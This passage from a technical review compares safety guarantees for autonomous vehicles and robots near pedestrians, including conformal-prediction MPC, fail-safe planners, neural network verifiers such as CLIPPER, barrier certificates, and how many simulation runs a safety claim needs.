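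Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas use this observation in *Recursively feasible shrinking-horizon MPC in dynamic environments with conformal prediction guarantees*. Their controller remembers every forecast it has made for a future moment τ, and a planned position is acceptable if it is safe according to at least one of them:

max over s = 0, …, t of [c(x(τ), ŷ(τ|s)) − L·C(τ|s)] ≥ 0,

where ŷ(τ|s) is the forecast made at time s and C(τ|s) is its margin. Each new forecast adds another way to satisfy the constraint, so the set of acceptable positions can only grow. A plan that was acceptable once stays acceptable, and the shifted-plan argument works again.

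This is safe only if all the forecasts hold simultaneously. Lindemann and colleagues' margins do not ensure that, because their closed-loop guarantee covers only the one-step-ahead forecasts. Stamouli and colleagues therefore extend Yu and colleagues' single score to cover every combination of s and τ. A 20-step run has 210 such combinations.

The theorem shows that if the first planning problem has a solution, every later one certainly does too. It also shows that the whole run is safe with at least the chosen probability.

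The planning horizon reaches to the end of the mission and shrinks as the robot proceeds, so a plan can't lead into a dead end just beyond its last step. But the first plan must avoid everyone for the entire run, using margins for even the most distant forecasts. No such plan existed in Lindemann and colleagues' 30-second driving test, while the experiment by Stamouli and colleagues lasted two and a half seconds.

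In the study's simulation, a robot had to avoid three ORCA pedestrians and reach a target at exactly the twentieth step. With 610 calibration runs and a target of 90 percent, the new method's regions contained 973 of 1,000 test runs. Lindemann and colleagues' method, which had wider regions, contained 984. In one test run examined in detail, the older controller classified the target as safe at the start but unsafe two steps later, and it found no plan. The new controller kept the target reachable throughout. A single run can only illustrate the difference, and requiring arrival at a fixed step makes the older controller more likely to fail.

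The relaxed constraint can end up forbidding nothing when a pedestrian does something surprising. Suppose the second forecast in the example had been 10 m, with a margin of 1.5 m. It would forbid 6.5 to 13.5 m, while the first forecast forbids −4 to 4 m. Every position is safe according to at least one of them, so the car may plan to drive through the place where the pedestrian is now heading. The theorem still holds because the two forecasts can't both be right, and such a conflict occurs in at most 10 percent of runs. A designer would presumably want the car to brake in those runs, and could use the conflict as the signal to do so.

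The guarantee also requires that the robot does not affect the pedestrians. If it does, the first forecast describes how they respond to the first plan. Once the robot changes its plan, that forecast may be wrong, and the controller should not use it to allow a position that the newer forecast rules out.

### A fail-safe plan before every step

A controller can also keep an emergency plan ready at all times. Brüdigam pairs a stochastic planner, which disregards unlikely behaviour, with a fail-safe planner that avoids collisions whatever other drivers legally do. The stochastic planner proposes a control. Before applying it, the controller predicts where it would take the car and looks for a fail-safe plan from there.

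- If it finds one, the car applies the proposed control and stores the fail-safe plan, with full braking to a standstill added at the end.
- If the stochastic planner has no proposal, the controller looks for a fail-safe plan from the present state and carries out its first control.
- If the fail-safe planner finds nothing in either case, the car carries out the next control of the plan it stored earlier.

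The proof is again a shifted-plan argument. The stored plan already allows for every legal behaviour, so no legal action by other drivers can invalidate the rest of it. If the car starts with a safe plan, it always has one. The risk that the stochastic planner accepts affects how smoothly and quickly the car drives, but not whether it is safe.

Brüdigam tested the pair on a simulated three-lane highway with five other vehicles. In ordinary traffic, the fail-safe planner alone never overtook anyone. Its penalty score, based mainly on departures from the desired speed, was about 40,000, compared with 11 for the pair. In the constructed emergency, one vehicle braked to a halt and another swerved into the centre lane as the controlled car was moving into it. The stochastic planner alone could no longer find a plan, and the car crashed. With the fail-safe planner added, the car broke off the lane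 change, returned to its lane and overtook later.

The pair also completed 1,000 runs from random starting positions without a collision. In those runs the other vehicles kept their lanes and speeds, so the runs tested overtaking more than emergencies.

Speed could be a problem in practice. The two optimisations took 0.26 seconds on average in ordinary traffic and 0.37 seconds in the emergency, but the car has to act every 0.2 seconds. When they finish late, Brüdigam would use the stored plan, which is safe but would have the car braking much of the time. He expects other solvers to be faster.

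The proof assumes that other drivers obey the traffic rules, that the car can brake at least as hard as they can, and that its model of its own motion is exact. The car can still drive on a highway under these assumptions, because other vehicles have limited options and the rules exclude many of them. Pedestrians are less constrained, since they can turn round in a single step.

### Switching when someone behaves unusually

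A controller that allowed for every movement a pedestrian could physically make would seldom get across a busy street. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) presents SODA-MPC, which plans this way only for pedestrians whose behaviour does not resemble the training data.

Several small networks forecast the pedestrian's path from recent positions, and the controller uses their average as the forecast. To measure how unfamiliar the pedestrian's behaviour is, it takes the largest singular value of the forecasts' covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the forecasts differ most. Conformal prediction on held-out data sets a threshold that this value exceeds about 4 percent of the time when the behaviour is familiar. At each replanning step, the car avoids the average forecast if the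 value is below the threshold. Otherwise, it ignores the networks and avoids every position the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed.

The tests used recorded pedestrians at a simulated crossing. In a second version, which Contreras and colleagues call "insurance fraud", the pedestrian walks normally for 1.3 seconds and then runs at the car. Each method had 20 simulations. SODA-MPC never hit anyone and got past the ordinary pedestrian in 60 percent of cases. Lindemann and colleagues' planner did equally well with ordinary pedestrians but collided with the pedestrian who ran at the car. A car that always planned for the worst case avoided all collisions but never reached its goal. Twenty runs are again too few to rule out a collision rate above 10 percent.

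Conformal prediction can limit false alarms but not missed detections, because the calibration data contain no unusual behaviour. The detector recognised the attack 91.3 percent of the time and raised false alarms 4.4 percent of the time. Contreras and colleagues also tried it with Trajectron++, counting a pedestrian as unusual if any moment of the walk exceeded the threshold. It missed 19 of 230 attackers (8.3 percent) and flagged 13.9 percent of 6,230 ordinary pedestrians. The false alarm rate was meant to be about 4 percent per moment, but false alarms accumulate over a walk, just as risk accumulates over a run.

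When the detector flags nothing, the car keeps no margin for prediction error around the average forecast. A pedestrian who behaves normally can end up half a metre from where the networks all predict they will be, and the method does not bound how often this happens.

Another weakness of SODA-MPC is that it looks for an escape only after the alarm, whereas Brüdigam's controller checks that one exists before acting. Nothing in SODA-MPC's ordinary mode stops the car from getting so close to a pedestrian that no worst-case plan remains when the detector responds. The detector also evaluates only the pedestrian's motion, so someone who walks normally until a fast car provokes them will look familiar until then. Adding Brüdigam's check would remove this dependence on the detector, but it would also bring back much of the caution that the detector was meant to avoid.

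### When stopping is not enough

Most fallback plans end with the car stopped. A pedestrian can still walk up to a stopped car, so no fallback can guarantee the 2 m clearance.

Brüdigam narrows the goal to avoiding "self-inflicted" collisions. He defines a car as being in a safe state if it is within one lane, points along the road and is either stationary or slower than the vehicle ahead, though another vehicle may still hit it. This divides responsibility sensibly on a highway, where the rules settle most questions of fault, but it permits accidents that a different manoeuvre would have prevented. Stopping on a highway also risks a collision from behind.

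Around pedestrians, a designer could require that the car has stopped before anyone can touch it. At 5 m/s, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 0.7 seconds and 1.8 m. A pedestrian walking towards it at 2 m/s covers 1.4 m in that time, so the car has to begin braking at least 3.2 m away. At 12.5 m/s, it has to begin at least 14.7 m away. This requirement suits the shifted-plan argument, because a car that has begun to brake in time can keep braking. It is weaker than the 2 m clearance, but it would still force the car to slow down at crossings with people waiting on the kerb.

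Even this fails if someone runs faster than the designer assumed. For cases where such assumptions are wrong, Brüdigam developed a second controller that minimises the probability of a violation instead of keeping it below a limit. It can always select a plan, since one of the available plans must be the least dangerous, but it does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

### A tube around the whole run

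Other researchers bound the risk of the entire run directly. Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, compare the real system with an imaginary copy that receives the same controls but no random disturbances. They calculate a radius r(t) such that

P[‖X(t) − x(t)‖ ≤ r(t) for every t ≤ T] ≥ 1 − δ,

where X is the real path, x is the undisturbed one and δ is the risk allowed for the whole run. The real path stays inside a tube around the undisturbed path. The planner then shrinks the safe area by r(t) on all sides, which they call *set erosion*, and keeps the undisturbed path inside what is left. If it succeeds, the real path is safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

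If the designer can find a suitable terminal set, recursive feasibility follows easily. The undisturbed copy always ends up exactly where the last plan put it, so the shifted plan stays feasible. Measurements of the real system affect the objective but not the safety constraints.

The radius grows with the square root of log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed risk. Lowering that risk from one in a thousand to one in a million makes the tube at most 1.41 times as wide, whereas conformal prediction would need a thousand times as many recordings. To get this slow growth, Liu and colleagues assume that the disturbances average zero and that large ones are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution with a known spread.

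The width also depends on L, the largest factor by which the distance between two states can grow or shrink in one step. Old errors fade if L is 0.96, but can grow 45-fold over 40 steps if L is 1.1. Liu and colleagues added stabilising feedback to their test systems to bring L just below 1. They simulated 1,000 runs of a small vehicle among fixed obstacles and 1,000 of a quadrotor, and all were safe. The target was for 99.9 percent of runs to be safe. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on each run would still complete 1,000 runs without a failure 37 percent of the time, so the support for the 99.9 percent figure comes from the proof rather than the simulations.

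### A budget for the first violation

Cordiano and colleagues remove the assumption that the run ends at a fixed time. They add two yes-or-no variables to the system's state: one records whether the run has been safe so far, and the other is 1 only at the step of the first violation. The expected sum of the second variable over all steps is exactly the probability of ever violating the constraint. The designer can then limit that probability directly, to 10 percent for example, without the conservatism of the union bound.

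To stay within the budget, the method adds a penalty for the first violation and finds the policy with the lowest total cost. It raises the penalty if the policy is too risky and lowers it if the policy is too cautious. Neural networks learn the expected future cost for each state and penalty before the run, so the controller only has to look one step ahead.

In the test, a simulated vehicle had to get around a rectangular obstacle. From one starting point, the learned controller hit the obstacle in 4.5 percent of 200 runs, below the limit of 10 percent. An MPC that planned for 25 random samples of the disturbance hit it in 17 percent. The learned controller took 0.01 seconds per step, while the MPC took nearly 3 seconds. More samples would have made the MPC safer but slower.

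The networks only approximate the true cost, and the proof does not cover their errors. Of 185 starting points around the obstacle, 17 had a violation rate above the limit, and the worst reached 71 percent. The tests also lasted only 30 steps.

If a risk budget covers only the first violation, further violations carry no penalty once a run has failed, so the best policy is to ignore the constraint from then on. In the simulations, vehicles that had hit the obstacle continued through it along the route that minimized their control objective. A car that followed this policy could come within 1.9 m of one pedestrian and then stop making room for everybody else. To prevent this, the designer would have to also limit the risk at each later step or count every violation.

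Even then, coming just inside the 2 m limit would count the same as running someone over. In *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints*, Schießl, Ou and colleagues (2026) replace the probability with measures that depend on severity, such as the *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. They prove recursive feasibility and show that the constraints hold in closed loop at each time separately, though not for the run as a whole.

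### Disturbances that depend on the car

Most of these proofs separate the future into a part the controller plans and an error it cannot influence. Schießl and colleagues explicitly assume that disturbances are independent of the system's state and of the controls, so the designer can calculate the spread of the errors before the run, and changing the plan does not affect it. A pedestrian who steps back from a fast car violates this assumption. Stamouli and colleagues rule out such reactions by assuming that the robot's state does not change the distribution of the pedestrians' paths.

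Liu and colleagues' assumption is slightly less restrictive. But if a faster approach makes people retreat by 20 cm on average, the error no longer averages zero, and the tube is in the wrong place. The designer could correct this by adding the pedestrian to the system's state and the average reaction to its equations. The remaining error would still have to satisfy the original assumption at every speed. Near the point where people switch from crossing to waiting, a small change in the car's approach can produce a very different outcome, which makes L large and the tube wide.

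Cordiano and colleagues require disturbances with a fixed distribution, but their equations of motion can be almost any continuous function. In principle, the equations could include a rule for how pedestrians react, like Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' f_Y. But the method needs that rule to calculate expected costs, and nobody has it for real people. The rule also has to stay the same over time, unless the state tracks what people have learned about the car.

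The worst-case planners avoid the difficulty because they use no probabilities. A limit on walking speed holds whether or not a pedestrian is reacting to the car. Brüdigam's check would therefore still work among people who react, as long as they stay within the assumed limits and the car has stopped before they can reach it. The statistical forecast would then affect only how often the car has to fall back on its stored plan.

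## What can be verified about the networks

The methods so far mostly measure a network's errors from its outputs. But a trained network is a fixed formula, and the designer knows every number in it. A program called a *verifier* can therefore analyze the formula and prove that a property holds for every input in a region, including inputs that were never tested. Designers can now do this for small networks in simple control loops.

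### Bounding a small network by hand

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use one of the leading verifiers on control problems. The designer writes the property as F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. F can include more than the network. For example, it might be the clearance after the network has chosen a speed and the car has moved.

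Take a network with two neurons,

F(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) + 0.3, for x between −1 and 1.

For negative x, both neurons return zero and F is 0.3. For positive x, F is x + 0.3. The property is true, but a verifier cannot establish this by inspection in a network with thousands of neurons.

The crudest method computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so F is at least 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7. This bound is too loose to show that F is never negative, because it combines a first neuron at 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with a second neuron at 1, which requires x = 1, and no x satisfies both.

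*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of x. If a neuron's input z can lie anywhere from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. If the range does not include both signs, ReLU is exactly 0 or exactly z and needs no approximation. To bound F from below, the verifier uses the lower line for the first neuron, which F adds, and the upper line for the second, which F subtracts:

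F(x) ≥ 2αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.3 = (2α − 0.5)x − 0.2.

The best choice is α = 0.25, which gives F ≥ −0.2. In a deep network, the verifier starts at the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until only x is left. Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation to that of an ordinary gradient calculation. The verifier tunes the slopes α automatically, which is why its name begins with α.

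The bound is still negative, so the verifier splits the region at x = 0. On the left half, both neurons are off and F is 0.3. On the right half, both are on and F = 2x − x + 0.3 ≥ 0.3. The two halves cover every input, so the proof is complete. The range method would still return a lower bound of −0.7 on the right half, and would succeed only after cutting that half into pieces narrower than 0.3.

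This procedure is called *branch and bound*. The verifier computes bounds, splits any region where they are too loose, and repeats. It can split the inputs, as here, or split a neuron into its on and off cases. Fifty undecided neurons have about 10¹⁵ on-off combinations, so success depends on settling most of these combinations early. Graphics processors help by bounding tens of thousands of pieces at once.

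The verifier also searches for a counterexample, because a single one disproves the property being checked. It returns one of three answers: verified, falsified or unknown. "Unknown" usually means time ran out, and it does not imply that the network is unsafe.

### Adding the car

A controller's output changes the state, which becomes its next input. To show that a car stays safe for 50 steps, a verifier has to bound the network's output and the car's motion 50 times, and small errors can grow at every step.

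Suppose a system moves by x(k+1) = x(k) − u(k), and its controller chooses u = 0.5x, so the state halves at every step. A verifier that bounds x and u separately ignores the fact that u is large only when x is large, so its bounds grow instead. If x starts between −1 and 1, the verifier computes that u is between −0.5 and 0.5 and that the next state is between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps its range extends to about 58 in each direction, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

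The car's motion also needs bounds. Its forward progress is its speed times the cosine of its heading, which is neither linear nor a ReLU. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a verifier that handles the car and the network in the same calculation. It encloses each nonlinear part of the motion between an upper and a lower surface built on a grid, then replaces each surface with a plane so that it can pass linear bounds through both the motion and the network. Where the planes are too loose, CLIPPER can split the range of a state at any step of the run, not only at the start. With the same number of splits, the final bounds were 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter in volume when it also split intermediate states than when it split only the starting states.

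The tests used 12 problems from the 2025 edition of an annual verification competition, converted to discrete time steps. The required property is false in four of them. The table shows the other eight, with times on a desktop computer.

| System | State variables | Neurons in hidden layers | Steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 0.5 s | 10.0 s |
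| Cart with a rotating actuator | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Simple car | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Robot passing an obstacle, robustly trained network | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Same robot, ordinary network | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | no proof | no proof |
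| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | no proof | no proof |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight problems, and no other tool solved either of the remaining two. Two older verifiers that enclose the motion in a similar way took over an hour and over four hours on the simple car. Progress is therefore quick, but Akinwande and colleagues write that the best solvers cannot yet handle the networks and dynamics that autonomous systems need. The simple car's network has about 3,500 parameters, while a modern traffic predictor typically has millions.

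The run times also depend on how many starting states each proof covers. The simple car starts about 10.5 units from its goal, in a box 0.05 units wide in each direction, with its heading and speed fixed to within 0.01. Covering a 10-by-10 square of starting positions with such boxes, for that one narrow range of headings and speeds, would take 40,000 proofs, or about 37 days at 79 seconds each. Larger boxes may work and would require fewer proofs, but they loosen the bounds.

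Cameras make the problem much harder. In a second test, a car approaches a stopped obstacle and a convolutional network decides how hard to brake. Another network generates the camera image from the distance, so the proof covers only generated images. Earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those, leaving 2,752 open. In 1,105 of the settled cells, the car would stop in time even if the network braked as little as it can, so analysing the network added only 11 cells. The image experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, for a system with two state variables.

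### A network that copies the planner

A designer who replaces the optimiser with a network can state exactly what the network should do, which is to return nearly the same control. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) choose a limit ε on the difference between the two controls and design a robust MPC that tolerates any disturbance up to that size. If the network stays within ε, the MPC's guarantees, including recursive feasibility, also hold for the network.

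The remaining task is to prove the limit for states that are not in the training data. Let κ be the optimiser's control law and κ_NN the network's. Suppose that moving the state by some distance changes the first by at most L_MPC times that distance and the second by at most L_NN times it, and that the network is within ε_D of the optimiser at every training state. Then for a state x and a nearby training state x*,

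‖κ(x) − κ_NN(x)‖ ≤ (L_MPC + L_NN)‖x − x*‖ + ε_D.

The right-hand side is at most ε if every state has a training state within

δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN).

The example is a chemical reactor with four concentrations as its state and one control. ε is 0.05, a tenth of the control's range, and ε_D is 0.01. The two constants are about 3.15 and 3.5, so δ is 0.006, and covering the state space at that spacing required solving 6.4 million planning problems. The resulting network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons and takes 0.59 milliseconds per decision, about 35 times faster than the optimiser's 20.7. In 100 simulated runs, neither controller broke a constraint, and the network's largest error was 0.0009.

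That error is almost 60 times smaller than the limit, and the difference makes the controller more cautious. The robust MPC has to allow for a disturbance that grows along the plan. By the ninth step, the allowance takes about 0.05 from each side of a permitted range 0.4 wide, so the plan can use only three quarters of the range.

The proof relies on an estimate of L_MPC. Alsmeier and colleagues enforce L_NN during training, but they measure L_MPC numerically at 10,000 points, and a steeper stretch between those points would invalidate δ. Steep stretches are likely near pedestrians, because the best plan can jump from one manoeuvre to another. The theorem allows such jumps if each state has a close training state on the same side of the jump, but the designer has no general way to check this condition because the regions between jumps can have any shape.

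Pedestrians also add state variables. In the reactor example, each additional variable with the same range would multiply the number of samples by about 67. Adding one pedestrian's two coordinates at that resolution would require solving about 28 billion problems, which would take more than 18 years on a single processor thread at 20.7 milliseconds each.

### A network that marks the safe states

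Another network can tell the controller which states are safe to enter. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a network V whose output is zero or negative for states it marks as safe. A verifier then has to prove two things for every state x:

- If V(x) ≤ 0, then x satisfies the safety constraint.
- If V(x) ≤ 0 and a fixed backup controller acts for one step, then V is still zero or negative at the next state.

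If the system starts in the marked set, these two conditions together keep it safe for any number of steps, because the second keeps it in the set and the first ensures that every state in the set is safe. The verifier only has to examine one step, so it avoids the errors that build up over CLIPPER's 50 steps. While driving, the controller checks which state its preferred action would lead to. If that state is outside the set, the backup controller takes over.

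Clement and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, on systems with two to six state variables. Verification took 3 to 70 seconds on average, and training and verification together took 2 to 33 minutes. The certified sets contained 97 percent of the truly safe states for a pendulum, 70 percent for a robot arm and 45 percent for a cart balancing a pole, and a controller restricted to these sets cannot use the remaining safe states.

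Clement and colleagues also tested the method on a small racing car. In a detailed simulator, the ordinary controller hit an obstacle in all five runs, while the car with the safety check hit none. But the backup controller alone crashed in four of the five, although the verifier had proved that it never leaves the marked set. The proof covers a neural approximation of a simplified car in a corridor of constant width, whereas the simulator added a steering delay and disturbances to the car's perception. When the predicted state fell outside the certified set, the protected car also braked, which the theorem does not cover. The researchers state that their guarantee requires the learned model of the car under the backup controller to be exact, and suggest that an extra margin could absorb its errors.

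A *neural barrier function* does the same job in continuous time. In SPARC the barrier h was a formula. When a network B takes its place, the verifier must prove that every state with B(x) ≥ 0 is safe, and that in each such state some available control satisfies

dB/dt ≥ −αB(x),

where α is now a positive constant. The rate dB/dt contains the network's gradient, so bounding the network's output is not enough. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extend linear bounds to the gradient and to its product with the system's motion. Earlier verifiers either reasoned about the exact nonlinear condition, which limited them to small networks, or required ReLU neurons. The new method accepts most kinds of neuron and, in their experiments, verified larger networks than the exact methods could.

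A designer can also build part of the guarantee into the network. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) computes the distance to the nearest obstacle directly and trains a network only to predict how much to subtract from it. The network's output is never negative, so even when it is wrong, the set marked as safe never includes an obstacle that the robot has detected. The set can still wrongly include states in which the robot is going too fast to stop in time, so Derajić calls the resulting functions "barrier candidates". Derajić produces them for systems with up to 13 state variables.

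### Certificates for random motion

Those certificates allow for no randomness in how the system moves. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues dealt with random motion in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022), where a neural network plus noise describes how the system moves. Their certificate is a function B that is never negative, is at most η where the system starts and is at least 1 wherever it is unsafe. It must also satisfy

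E[B(x(k+1)) | x(k)] ≤ B(x(k)) + β

in every safe state, which means that B rises by at most β per step on average. If the run stops at the first violation, the expected final value of B is at most η + βT after T steps. Since B is at least 1 at a violation and never below zero,

P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ η + βT.

With η = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, the risk over a 40-step crossing is at most 1.4 percent. After 9,900 steps, or 16.5 minutes at ten steps a second, the bound reaches 100 percent and no longer guarantees anything. Mazouz and colleagues used linear bounds on the network to make the search for B a convex problem.

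This kind of certificate could in principle include a pedestrian. The designer would add the pedestrian's position to the state and model how people move in response to the car with a network plus noise. The proof would then cover the pedestrian's reactions, but only as modeled, and the designer would still have to show that real pedestrians move that way.

### The verification gap

A verifier proves statements of the form "for every input in this region, this network has this property". The designer wants to claim that the car keeps its distance from real people with a stated probability. To support that claim, the proof needs three further facts: the sensors report the true state, the car moves as its model predicts, and people do only what the proof allowed for. The *verification gap* is whichever of these remain unproved. Engineers can test the first two on a track with known obstacles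 and road surfaces. They cannot test the third without people, who may respond differently once the car's policy changes.

The predictor is the only network in the controller without a formal specification. The network that copies the planner has to match an optimiser, and the one that represents the safe set has to satisfy two inequalities. A computer can evaluate the optimiser and both inequalities. The predictor has to output where a pedestrian will be, but its weights do not determine where the pedestrian goes, so a proof about its outputs cannot show that the predictions are correct.

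Some properties of a predictor are still worth proving. A designer could verify that it never forecasts someone moving faster than a person can run, or that a small change in the car's plan never shifts the forecast by more than a set amount. The second property would limit how much the optimiser can appear to improve a plan by exploiting the network's sensitivity to small changes. But a predictor that always forecasts that the pedestrian will wait has both properties, and it would be wrong 30 percent of the time at the hypothetical crossing where 30 of 100 pedestrians step out.

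The cruise-control benchmark illustrates the gap with one other driver, whose lead car starts at 32 to 32.2 m/s and brakes according to a fixed equation. CLIPPER takes half a second to prove that the following car keeps its distance for five seconds. The proof does not apply if the lead driver brakes harder than the equation specifies. A designer could have the verifier check every braking rate up to some maximum, but that would again be worst-case planning.

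Conformal prediction supplies the missing link statistically. Let C be the margin around the forecast ŷ, and y the person's true position. Then

P(unsafe) ≤ P(‖y − ŷ‖ > C) + P(unsafe and ‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ C).

Verification can reduce the second term to zero by proving that the controller is safe wherever the person is within the margin. The first term depends on people, and calibration keeps it below γ as long as the recordings still represent how people behave around this car. With Wang and colleagues' tolerance of 15 percent, even a flawless proof about every network in the car would still allow a 15 percent chance of a violation at each step. Proofs are most useful for ruling out failures caused by the car's own software, leaving the whole tolerance for human behaviour.

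The same gap limits the more ambitious proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, that advanced AI systems in general should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Their framework combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a programme on the idea. Critics such as Andrew Dickson objected the same year that a proof concerns symbols and not the physical world, and that nobody can model people or biology precisely enough for the result to apply to them. The proposal allows the world model to be probabilistic and to include estimates of its own uncertainty, which answers part of the objection, but someone must still justify those probabilities. The control research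 of 2026 is far from testing the idea at that scale. CLIPPER's largest benchmarks have 12 state variables, and the closest thing to a person in any of them is the lead car with its fixed braking.

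## What simulations and trials can show

Verification does not establish how people behave around the car. The designer can learn that only by running the whole controller, first among simulated people and then among real ones. A test's value depends on the number of runs and on how closely the people in it resemble those the car will meet.

### How many runs a claim needs

With nine pedestrians and the simple model of the car, Wang and colleagues' controller succeeded in all 200 test runs. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of 200 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

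(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015.

A perfect score is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.5 percent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is roughly 3/n.

With one pedestrian the controller failed once. The limit is then the p at which zero or one failure has a probability of 5 percent:

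(1 − p)²⁰⁰ + 200p(1 − p)¹⁹⁹ = 0.05,

which gives about 2.4 percent.

To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, a designer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. For one in a million, the number is about three million. If one run fails, these numbers rise to about 47,000 and 4.7 million.

The same calculation for some of the other simulations gives these limits:

| Test | Runs | Failures | Upper limit on the true rate |
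|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues, merging traffic | 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| Contreras and colleagues, pedestrian who runs at the car | 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| Lindemann and colleagues, intersection | 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Brüdigam, highway | 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, vehicle among fixed obstacles | 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

It takes fewer runs to show that one controller is better than another. With five pedestrians, Wang and colleagues' controller failed once in 200 runs and the adaptive conformal method failed 15 times. If the two were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the new controller would occur less than once in 3,000 comparisons. With one pedestrian, the new controller failed once and the adaptive conformal method six times, a difference that would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time.

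Computing time is not a serious obstacle to larger tests. A crossing of 40 steps at 105 ms each takes about four seconds to compute, so three million crossings would take about 146 days on one machine, or a day and a half on 100. The SPARC study ran 100,000 trials, enough to estimate its collision rate of 1.62 percent to within a tenth of a percentage point, but only for pedestrians who behave as the simulator's do.

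### How simulated people move

The social force model behind Wang and colleagues' pedestrians treats each person as a particle with mass m and velocity v:

m · dv/dt = F_vehicle + F_destination + ξ.

where ξ is the random noise. The real data that Wang and colleagues cite in the model's support show pedestrians filmed from above in controlled experiments and on a crowded campus.

*Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance*, or ORCA, assumes that at every step each person picks the velocity closest to the one they want, subject to a speed limit and one linear constraint for each neighbour or obstacle. The constraints rule out velocities that would lead to a collision within a set time. "Reciprocal" means that two people who are about to collide share the correction equally. If they need to change their relative sideways speed by 0.4 m/s, each contributes 0.2 m/s. If a robot relies on this rule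 and meets someone who doesn't react because they are looking at a phone, it makes only half of the necessary correction, at least until it replans.

Wang and colleagues used one simulator to produce the training, calibration and test data. The study still tests their correction for a change of policy, because the controller drives differently from the car that collected the data, and the pedestrians respond to the difference. A failure would have exposed a mistake in the method or the code. But the test cannot show any way real people depart from the social force equation, because the predictor was trained on pedestrians that follow the equation, and the margins are based on errors in predicting those same pedestrians. If the forces vary smoothly with the car's position and speed, the errors also change gradually in the simulator, as the theorem assumes. That assumption is the one most in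 doubt at a real kerb. Calibrating on social-force pedestrians and testing on ORCA ones would take little extra work and provide a further check.

A planner's model of people can match the simulated people even more closely. *SICNav-Diffusion* (Samavi, Lem and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot controller that plans its own path and predicts people's responses in a single optimisation. A diffusion network forecasts where everyone intends to go, and ORCA, built into the planner as a constraint, adjusts those forecasts so that nobody collides. The team tested the controller in 500 simulated encounters with three people in a corridor 1.75 m wide. The simulated people also followed ORCA, so although the robot could not observe each person's goal, top speed or preferred clearance, its planner used the same form of rule that governed their movement.

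The robot reached its goal within 30 seconds in every encounter, which counted as success even if there were collisions. It had 0.006 collisions per second, or about 20 over the 500 runs, compared with 0.018 per second for an MPC that assumed constant velocities. The planner guarantees only that its plan avoids people where it predicts they will be, and the predictions were sometimes wrong even in a simulator built on the same rule.

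Shen and colleagues list this gap between simulation and reality first among the open problems for learned planners. They attribute it to noise, imperfect actuators, unmodelled behaviour and rare dangerous events.

### Tests in which nobody reacts

In some simulations, people don't react to the robot at all. *CN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) tests a safety filter among pedestrians who avoid one another but not the robot. The filter combines one learned barrier function per pedestrian, each based on the worst a pedestrian with limited speed and turning rate could do. The team ran 100 random scenarios for each crowd size, from 5 to 15 people for a ground robot and up to 20 for a quadrotor. Success rates were up to 18 percent higher than with the best competing method, but they fell as the crowd grew.

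A test in which pedestrians don't react to the robot is harder than reality in one respect, because nobody makes way for it. It is easier in another, because a new policy can't change how the pedestrians behave and so causes no distribution shift.

Benchmarks that replay recorded traffic have the same limitation. Everyone else follows the recorded path whatever the car does. If the car brakes earlier than the original driver, the vehicle behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. If the car speeds towards a pedestrian who waited for a slower vehicle in the recording, the pedestrian still waits. Replay can thus penalise cautious driving and reward bold driving. It also keeps a conformal margin valid where it would fail on a street, as in Lindemann and colleagues' intersection test, where the pedestrians followed recorded paths.

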